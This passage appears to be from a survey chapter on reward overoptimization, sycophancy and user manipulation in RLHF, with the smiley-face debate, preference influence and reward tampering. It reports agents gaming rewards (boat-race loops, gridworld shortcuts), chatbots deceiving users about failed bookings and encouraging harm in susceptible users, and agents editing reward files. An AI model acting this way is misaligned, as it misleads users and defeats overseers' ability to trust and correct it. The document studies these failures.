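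*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped, but they found no clear rule for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes accurate scaling laws as a goal.

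The same rise and fall occurs when the reward does not come from approval. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. Its reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. Its true score, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. When they restricted training to directions of change learned from a few steps on clean data, the true score stayed above 0.5.

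### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers usually penalize a model for drifting from the starting model, with the drift measured as KL divergence. The penalty is meant to keep training from pushing the model so far that quality begins to fall. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, quality was the same with or without the penalty.

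Whether a penalty can work depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The chance of an error drops at least exponentially with its size in a light tail, and more slowly in a heavy one.

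Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show why a KL penalty fails when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose a policy copies the starting model except on a small share, 10/t, of replies, where it gives a reply that the reward model overrates by at least t points. This raises the average reward by about 10 points, whatever t is. The table gives the policy's KL divergence from the starting model when the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t² (a heavy tail) or e⁻ᵗ (a light one).

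| Size of error, t | Share of replies changed | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make the penalty arbitrarily small by favoring rarer and larger errors. It earns a high reward while nearly all its replies are unchanged, so people get no better work. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. With the light tail, larger errors are so much rarer that the penalty stays near 10. If the errors are light-tailed and also independent of true quality, weakening the penalty allows true quality to rise without limit.

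The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues stress that training might arrive at different ones. They also tested two open reward models for heavy tails, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for inputs with extreme scores found little worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of replies would have required 13.35 units of KL divergence to gain about 0.03 points of reward. But errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality, so the light-tailed guarantee may not apply either.

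Bounding the reward prevents this particular failure. A rating from 0 to 10 is already bounded, but a reward model's score usually is not.

### Reward models in 2026

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested reward models directly on their benchmark RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of answers covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. One answer in each pair is sound, and the other has a deliberate flaw, such as fake authority, a missing step in the reasoning or an answer to a slightly different question. Lawyers drafted or revised the sound answers for 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance. A language model then rewrote each answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the pairs. The other 419 pairs came from an existing general benchmark.

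Eight open reward models scored the sound answer higher in an average of 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, where chance would give 50%. Some results were much worse than these averages. When the flawed answer had lost its necessary caveats, one model with 3 billion parameters scored the sound answer higher only 21% of the time, so training an AI on its scores would strongly encourage unwarranted confidence. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.9%, which was lower than the 82.8% averaged by a different 3-billion-parameter model.

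In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested whether capable language models avoid obvious exploits in a reward. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, into text. Each puzzle in their specification group has an observed reward, which the agent can pursue, and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one puzzle, a shortcut brings a punishment only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini got an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4. In a version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth on one arrow to collect the reward for crossing it, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

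The prompts did not state the goal, so some failures may have come from confusion. Telling another Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that the Thinking model scored without being told. Confusion could also look like good behaviour, as when the Thinking model did well in a puzzle about accepting shutdown because it mistook the shutdown tile for something to collect.

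The training runs are better evidence because they show what optimisation adds. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on the observed reward. Before training, none of them had shown a gap between observed reward and hidden score. After training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models got about 22 observed points in the boat race and a hidden score near zero. They found the back-and-forth trick so early that they never tried a full lap. Giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their own history and rewarding randomness all failed to fix this. The rewards were simple rules and the puzzles are tiny, so the results show how models can get stuck on an exploit, but not how often approval training goes wrong.

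### When people approve of wrong answers

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the large reward model was right by definition, but real overseers can approve of something they would reject if they saw it properly. Gao and colleagues point to a robot hand that Christiano and colleagues trained on human feedback in 2017. The hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned only to appear to do so, which Skalse and colleagues say it did by moving between the camera and the ball. A second camera might have exposed the trick, though an agent can also spread a trick over several steps that each look harmless.

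Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary approval training does something similar with language. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one built from judgments of similar arguments and one from people's general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people who checked programs in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

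They then asked 35 people to judge answers in 3 minutes each, and 10 students to judge programs in 10 minutes each, with higher pay for correct judgments. Approval rose after training, but correctness barely improved. The last two columns show how often people accepted output that was wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong output accepted, before | Wrong output accepted, after |
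|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When the trained models argued for a wrong answer, they invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so people relied on a few tests they wrote themselves, and the programs passed them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the first test an evaluator tried. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the problem wasn't simply laziness.

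Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute that Wen and colleagues used ordinary training. They found that the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never received the passages. Neither it nor the language model being trained could therefore learn what was true, and training could only make the arguments sound more persuasive. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of a realistic human evaluation.

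Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as it had in the original set-up. They did not repeat the human study or retrain on the programming task, where the code had also cut short about a third of the prompts.

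This makes the original rates a poor guide to how much typical RLHF misleads people. They still show what can happen when neither the system nor the people rewarding it can check the truth. The user who has not read the ten reports is in a similar position. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on user feedback has already had this effect in deployed systems.

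### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users and please them. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

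The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can press after a reply. OpenAI considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the company explained, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up records how a reply feels when someone reads it. A person who gets enthusiastic support for a bad plan may well press thumbs-up and find out weeks later that the plan was bad.

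OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that the company told its testers to look at tone and style but did not mention sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off". But in A/B tests, which compare versions on real users, people liked the update, so the company launched it. Immediate user reactions had shaped the training and then helped decide whether it had worked, so the A/B tests were unlikely to reveal what those reactions missed.

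In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to add more safeguards for honesty. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, the company later said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use would become a larger part of its safety work. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. For instance, it might teach a model to single out users who are easy to win over.

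### Training on hearts

Meta published a much more detailed experiment of this kind. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on "love" reactions, the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to replies. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

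Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the chance that a reply would get one, using a million replies chosen so that 10% had hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

They then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

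| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means only about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. Replies containing "bye" rose from 720 to 2,800 per 100,000. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, for example when a user typed gibberish.

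This is a clear case of causal Goodhart. People often give a heart when a conversation ends well, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and the chatbot then said goodbye in conversations that users didn't want to end. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

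Not all of the extra hearts came from this trick. The tone became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where warmth may be part of what people want. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to correct for those low scores. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply is also helpful, so that "bye" earns a reward at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

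### Measuring sycophancy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how a slight preference for agreement can grow during training. They give a model prompts that convey a false belief, such as a question about why experts lie about climate change, and measure sycophancy as the share of replies that endorse the belief. This measure excludes mistakes that the user did nothing to suggest.

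In the first step, people who compare replies tend to favour those that agree with the user, so the reward model scores agreement higher than correction. In the second step, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is now the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose 30% of a model's replies endorse a false belief and these replies score 0.5 points more than corrections. The share rises to 54% at a strength of 2 and to 76% at a strength of 4. If the model initially strongly favours the correct answer and endorses the belief only 1% of the time, a strength of 2 raises this to only about 2.7%.

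Optimising for approval can make a model more sycophantic even when corrections score higher on average. If a few sycophantic replies get extremely high scores, strong optimisation will steer the model towards them. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps between agreement and correction were common in their experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before training. They prove that this changes the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. The penalty does not remove sycophancy the model already had. Developers also need to know which prompts contain false beliefs, since penalizing agreement with a user who is right would do harm.

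The sycophancy category of RewardHackBench gives an idea of how often reward models preferred agreement to a sound answer in 2026. Each pair sets a sound answer against a flawed one that goes along with the user too readily or drops a caveat it should have kept. The eight reward models scored the sound answer higher in 63% to 86% of pairs, so even the best of them rewarded the sycophantic answer about one time in seven. These figures don't measure sycophancy in finished chatbots, which also depends on the rest of their training.

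Liu and colleagues raised the range to between 84% and 97% without retraining the models. A reward model of this type scores an answer by weighting each component of its internal representation of that answer. The researchers took pairs where the model had scored the flawed answer higher, worked out how the representations of the two answers differed, and removed that difference from the weights. The method needs examples of a flaw to correct for it, so developers still have to notice what their overseers are missing.

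## When the system changes the people who approve

A user who gave a misleading summary a 9 will lower the rating once a colleague points out the error. But if the assistant has spent three months persuading the user that such errors don't matter, the user may see the error and still give a 9. This kind of influence is harder to undo, because the rating now reflects the user's sincere opinion and better information won't correct it.

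People's standards also change without any help from AI, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use what would have happened if the system had done nothing. They write θ for a person's "cognitive state", which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A system with policy π influences the person if

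P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. In words, the person's likely development with the system differs from the likely development without it. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for that objective influences the person.

Because θ includes beliefs, this definition covers more than changed standards and can include some deception. The "doing nothing" baseline is also hard to define for an assistant that someone uses every day. Without the assistant, the user might sort the mail by hand or switch to a competitor's assistant, and each would affect the user's standards differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define in practice and use it mainly for theoretical analysis.

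### When influence is welcome

By this definition, every good teacher influences their pupils. A user who learns some statistics from an assistant will probably give lower ratings to reports that ignore margins of error. Most people would call that change an improvement, and tutoring systems and therapy chatbots exist to cause such changes.

Asking people afterwards whether they are glad they changed is an unreliable test, because the influence that changed them may also have produced their approval. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than nagging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content about it. The assistant's influence has led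 her to approve of a change that would have horrified her earlier self.

Asking people beforehand has the opposite problem. Someone who finds margins of error tedious may not want to learn to care about them, yet may be grateful afterward for having learned. Much of the theory of influence is about whether to go by what people want before a change or after it, and a 2001 proposal shows how easy this question is to miss.

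### Reinforcing machines with human happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) of the University of Wisconsin proposed replacing Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with an emotion, unconditional love for all humans. Laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them.

In this design, fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not. The machines could also learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions as reward. People would not have to give approval deliberately, because looking pleased would count as approval.

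Hibbard foresaw some of the dangers. He warned that a machine maximising average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, and said that machines should have no values in their own interest.

### The smiley-face dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued against the idea on a mailing list in 2003. He said such a machine could satisfy its reward with "euphoride", an imaginary happiness drug, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins, and that it would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine would have a model of long-term happiness that linked happiness to family, freedom and meaningful work, and drug addiction to unhappiness. He compared the machine to a baby, whose love for its mother starts with warmth and milk and becomes much richer.

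In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He wrote that a network that had learned to recognise smiling faces might classify a tiny picture of a smiley face the same way, and asked whether a superintelligence rewarded by this network would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. In his first message of the exchange, he wrote that a superintelligence would "certainly not be fooled".

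Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the AI isn't given its code to check against what the programmers meant, because "The AI *is* the code." Early in its development, the AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so trainers never get the chance to mark one as wrong. Once it can make them, the frowns of a few programmers carry little weight compared with a vast number of tiny smiles.

Yudkowsky then separated two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. A machine can easily tell two images apart because their pixels differ, but that doesn't settle which of them counts as a smile. *Magical Categories* gives an example in which the training data are three smiles, marked positive, and a number of frowns, cats, boats and cars, marked negative. The machine later comes across a molecular smiley face. One rule that fits all the training data classes it as a smile, and another rule that fits equally well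 does not. A superintelligence would know that the object was unusual, but it couldn't work out from this which rule to follow.

Hibbard replied that people agree very widely about categories such as "human", and that a machine would learn the same categories if it were rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications. He had already moved to such a design in 2004, in which one learning process keeps updating its model of human happiness and is rewarded when people agree with it, while another learns how to act and is rewarded for human happiness. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, since the machine could now manufacture things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

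Both had a point about categories. Examples alone never determine a rule, but human agreement provides a lot of information, and continued training gives a machine far more of it than a fixed set of photographs does. Neither point matters if the machine can change the people it is supposed to agree with, a problem Yudkowsky also raised. He wrote that even with a perfect definition of a smile, the machine would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile", and start making copies. The face in this example is human, and the machine classifies it correctly.

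In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) took Hibbard's side and suggested adding code that checks the machine's plans against what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this in 2011 and objected that a machine trying to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this odd, because a machine that is supposed to ask before acting should have asked before the rewiring. He is right if asking first is a condition on every action. But if the machine is trying to obtain as many approvals as possible, it has a reason to rewire the programmers before asking them.

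In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard finally accepted that his idea was wrong. By then his proposal rewarded the AI for people's "long-term life satisfaction". The error, he wrote, was that the AI would modify humans so that it could satisfy them more easily. He credited the general point to Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. He still considered Yudkowsky's best-known objection, the smiley-face argument, mistaken, and called it moot. But in 2003 Yudkowsky had already given the example of a happiness drug, which would change people to make them easier to please.

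### Would an agent rewarded for smiles want smiles?

Hibbard and Yudkowsky both described machines that pursue whatever their reward measures. The person who opened a 2022 forum debate questioned this, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. In their example, a trainer watches through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever the agent's activities make the trainer smile. The agent might develop a collection of habits, such as telling a joke when someone is nearby, without valuing smiles or reward above everything else. People usually predict that the agent will kill the trainer and press the button forever, or paralyse the trainer's face into a smile, but the person who opened the debate found the first outcome improbable and the second highly speculative.

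Others replied that training favours compact solutions, and that a general problem-solver with a few simple goals is more compact than a long list of habits. Critics doubted that neural networks favour simplicity in this sense. They also pointed out that people, the only known example of general intelligence, don't plan every action around a simple goal. One participant, who had often used such scenarios, said they were outcomes that nobody knew how to rule out and were never meant as predictions.

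An agent can learn to influence its trainer even if it has no goal that involves the trainer's mood. If flattery puts the trainer in a mood to smile more easily, and the learning algorithm gives earlier actions credit for later rewards, training will strengthen the flattery.

### Whose preferences should count

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) proposes a fix in which people judge the future by the values they hold now. The AI builds a model of each person, lets the modelled person explore a simulated future, and asks them to rate it from 0 to 1. The AI gains nothing by altering people later, because their altered values don't affect the ratings. It also counts only people who exist now, so it has no reason to create new people who are easier to please.

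But people's values develop, and Hibbard thought it would be a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world according to our old ones. He asked whether anyone today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. He concluded that the AI must periodically update its record of what people value.

Carroll and colleagues examine this kind of choice more generally. A standard decision problem has one fixed reward function. In their model, the system's actions can change the person's cognitive state θ, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. If no policy is best under all of these reward functions, someone has to decide which reward functions count before any policy can be called optimal.

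Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Each day, an AI system can either show him some or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his old self. The old Bob values a day of conspiracy theories at −100, and the converted Bob values it at +100. Suppose a day of nothing is worth 0 to both, and the system plans for five days.

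| Whose preferences count | Conspiracy theories every day | Nothing every day | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −500 | 0 | Nothing |
| Bob's on each day | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 0 | Converts him |
| Bob's at the end | 500 | 0 | Converts him |

Using Bob's current or final preferences rewards the system for converting him. His displeasure on the first day lowers the reward under current preferences but not under final preferences, because the converted Bob looks back on that day with pleasure.

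Using Bob's initial preferences seems to give the right answer, but only because he started out sensible. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will show him conspiracy theories every day, and if he loses interest, it will convert him again. Updating the preferences periodically, as Hibbard proposed, may not help, because Bob will ask for more of the same each time.

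The same numbers can also fit a different story. Suppose the user finds margins of error tedious (−100) but, after the assistant has explained them, wants them in every report (+100). Judging by the user's initial preferences now rules out a useful lesson, while judging by the final ones allows it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a problem may not reveal whether influence is desirable. Their model also has no direct way to represent what people think about being changed, so it can't distinguish a student who asked for lessons from someone who was happy to stay ignorant.

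Rewarding an assistant according to a person's initial preferences doesn't even rule out influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then rates every day at −10.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already make these choices implicitly. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to using current preferences. Training a chatbot over long conversations against a reward model fitted at the start would come closest to using initial preferences. Standard RLHF resembles using final preferences, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

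### Shorter horizons and stricter rules

Influence often takes time to raise approval, so a system that plans less far ahead may have less reason to influence people. Suppose an assistant that wears down a user's standards loses 2 rating points a day for 20 days, then gains 1 point a day. It breaks even on day 60, so it has no incentive to do this if it plans for a month and a strong one if it plans for a year. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for problems with two cognitive states and a one-way switch between them. If the long-run average reward is higher after the switch than it could be without the switch, a system that maximises current approval will influence the person if it plans far enough ahead.

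However, some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately and do their harm later. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but later makes people trust the recommendations less. A system with a horizon of one step will always choose it, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Myopic optimisation can therefore encourage quick manipulation even though it removes the slow kind.

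Other objectives fail in similar ways. Developers could judge each day by the preferences the person would have had without the system, or forbid the system to change the person's development at all. With either rule, they give up on having the system help people improve their preferences. They could also treat one set of preferences as correct, but somebody would have to know which set that is.

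The most cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues consider allows a policy π only if every version of the person would think it at least as good as doing nothing (π_noop). In symbols, EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ, where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged from cognitive state θ. From the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no other passing policy would be better for one version without being worse for another. This allows influence that all the versions welcome. In both Bob's case and the lesson about margins of error, the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

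These are toy examples, chosen to show that each objective can fail, so they provide little evidence of how often it would. The system in them also knows the person's preferences and how they change, which makes the problem easier than it really is. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without any theory of whose preferences should count.

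### Training chatbots on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot could learn from user ratings, five months before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, which was trained partly on thumbs-up ratings. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, mostly played by another copy of the same model, who rated its replies good or bad. A training method that works with separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels then adjusted the chatbot before the next round.

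The researchers picked four situations where they expected trouble. In the first version of the experiment, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour.

| Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal | Encourage it and offer advice on how to do it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
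| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the bad consequences, so that more users try it |
| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same thing happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Only some of these behaviours change the users themselves. Agreeing with a user's politics exploits an opinion the user already holds, and inventing a booking is simply deception. The smoking case is the clearest example of influence, because the chatbot changed what users chose to do. Those who smoked enjoyed it and gave better ratings for the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

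It is also unrealistic for every user to reward encouragement to take drugs, so in a second version of the first situation, only some did. Their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were in the susceptible group, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while behaving well with everyone else. The result held even when the descriptions didn't say these users were gullible. The chatbot gets the highest total reward by giving each kind of user what that kind rewards. Paid raters are a little safer in this respect, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

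The safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples to the training data had little effect on how much the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also tried four versions of a filter in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Users might never notice this influence, whereas they would soon have discovered the lies.

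Filtering seems to have failed for two reasons. In the booking and smoking situations, the filter often didn't recognise the harm. In the other two, it removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests would not have caught the problem either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did not make the chatbot much less harmful. When the researchers asked one model to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

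The biggest limitation is that the users were simulated, although the 2% result makes this less serious, since a few real users like them would be enough for a chatbot to learn manipulation. The conversations were also only one or two turns long. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The experiment therefore shows that chatbots can learn to manipulate particular users within a short conversation, but it doesn't test whether a user's standards might slowly fall over months with the same assistant.

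### What flattering chatbots do to people

Experiments with real people show that a single conversation with an AI can shift someone's judgment. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using cases in which the community had decided that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

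They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict they read about and saw either a sycophantic AI reply or one that took the community's view. In the other, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The table shows the difference sycophancy made, on scales from 1 to 7.

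| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −0.49 (10%) |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The effects held across personality types and attitudes to AI. One possible reason for the effects is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often.

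The same replies therefore changed people's judgment and earned higher ratings, so training on approval would reinforce that influence. But the experiments measured people's stated intentions right after the conversation, and every group received an AI reply. Part of the difference between groups may come from the non-sycophantic AI persuading people that they were wrong, so the results don't show how much flattery changed people's judgment compared with no AI reply. The experiments also didn't test whether people later rated other work more generously.

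Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025 that sycophantic AI makes people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites this work among earlier findings that sycophantic language models raise users' confidence.

People can recognise heavy flattery. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants' sycophancy ratings were more than two standard deviations higher for highly sycophantic chatbots than for restrained ones. They noticed uncritical agreement and fawning much more than excitement.

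Some users turn against a chatbot once they notice that it flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected users' accounts of ChatGPT. Some wrote that its feedback became meaningless once they saw that it would validate any position, and some lost faith in their own work when they realised that their confidence came from flattery. Others valued the emotional support and the chance to explore ideas without being judged.

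Flattery raises the rating of one reply but damages trust later among users who feel let down. A developer who rewarded ratings over several months would discourage flattery that users eventually see through, but this would also give the system more time and more reason to influence users in ways they don't notice.

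## When the system takes over the reward signal

An assistant that can write to the file where its ratings are stored can give itself a 10 the same day, whereas getting higher ratings by wearing down a user's standards may take three months.

### Three places to tamper

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "reward process" for the machinery that gives an agent its reward. It usually includes a reward function, the program that computes the reward, and some way of collecting the information the program reads. It may also include a way for people to update the function or train it with feedback. An agent can tamper with any of these parts.

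| What the system interferes with | What the rated assistant might do | Another example |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | Change the program that turns ratings into reward so that it always returns 10 | A game-playing agent uses a bug in Super Mario to run its own code and set the score |
| The feedback that trains the function | Add invented ratings to the data used to train a reward model | An agent writes its own "update" and installs it in place of the manufacturer's |
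| The inputs that the function reads | Change the day's 6 to a 9 before the program reads it | A self-driving car uses a GPS fault to appear to be at its destination |

Everitt and colleagues count false feedback as a way of tampering with the reward function, because it also changes the function. They don't count gaming a badly written reward function as tampering. For example, the boat that circled to collect the same items repeatedly exploited a bad rule without changing the scoring.

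Whether an act is tampering depends on what the designers assumed would stay within normal limits. They expect a robot to change its camera's view by turning its head, but taping a picture of a diamond over the lens would violate their assumption that the camera shows the robot's surroundings.

The definition is wide enough to include a social media algorithm that alters its users' moods to get more likes, which Everitt and colleagues mention as a hypothesis. If the likes are sincere, "influencing the overseer" is a more useful label, because protecting the data would not stop the algorithm from altering moods.

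### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows which parts of a situation an agent might have a reason to change. It uses a square for the agent's decision, a diamond for its reward and circles for everything else, with arrows from causes to effects.

For the rated assistant, one chain of arrows runs from its decision to the quality of the work, then to the user's rating, the ratings file and the reward. If the assistant can edit the file, another arrow runs straight from the decision to the file. The developers want the assistant to raise its reward by improving the work, but an assistant with this second path can also raise it by editing the file.

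An agent has a control incentive on something if it can influence that thing and gets more reward by doing so. In the diagram, this is possible only for circles on a path from the decision to the reward. The ratings file is on such a path. A late train that puts the user in a bad mood is not, because the assistant can't affect the train, even though the train affects the rating. The heat from the assistant's computers isn't either, because the assistant affects it but it doesn't affect the reward.

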